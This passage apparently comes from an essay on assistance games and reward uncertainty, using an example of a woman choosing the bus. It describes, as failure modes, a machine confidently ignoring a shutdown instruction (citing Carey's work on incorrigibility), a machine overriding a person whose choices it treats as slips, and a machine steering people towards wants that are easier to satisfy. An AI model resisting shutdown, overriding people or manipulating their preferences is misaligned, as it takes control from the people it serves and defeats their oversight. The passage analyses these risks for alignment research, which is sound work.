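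This protection fails if the machine is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes cases where errors in the machine's model lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down. Uncertainty among several rewards does not help if all of them omit something that matters. If the woman takes the bus partly because of a promise to her neighbour, and every candidate reward covers only time, comfort and money, the machine may become very confident in the wrong reward.

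Assistance games also have a problem when people make mistakes. If the presses towards A are slips, a machine that maximises the agent's reward will take control. Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding a person, and point out that it can be the best policy even for a machine that knows the reward. A machine that can influence people may do better still by steering them towards wants that are easier to satisfy, if it assigns any probability to those new wants counting as genuine. People who value making their own decisions could object to both, but the machine will account for this only if the reward includes it. The button presses the agent made before any helper existed are no evidence of how much it minds losing control of the buttons.
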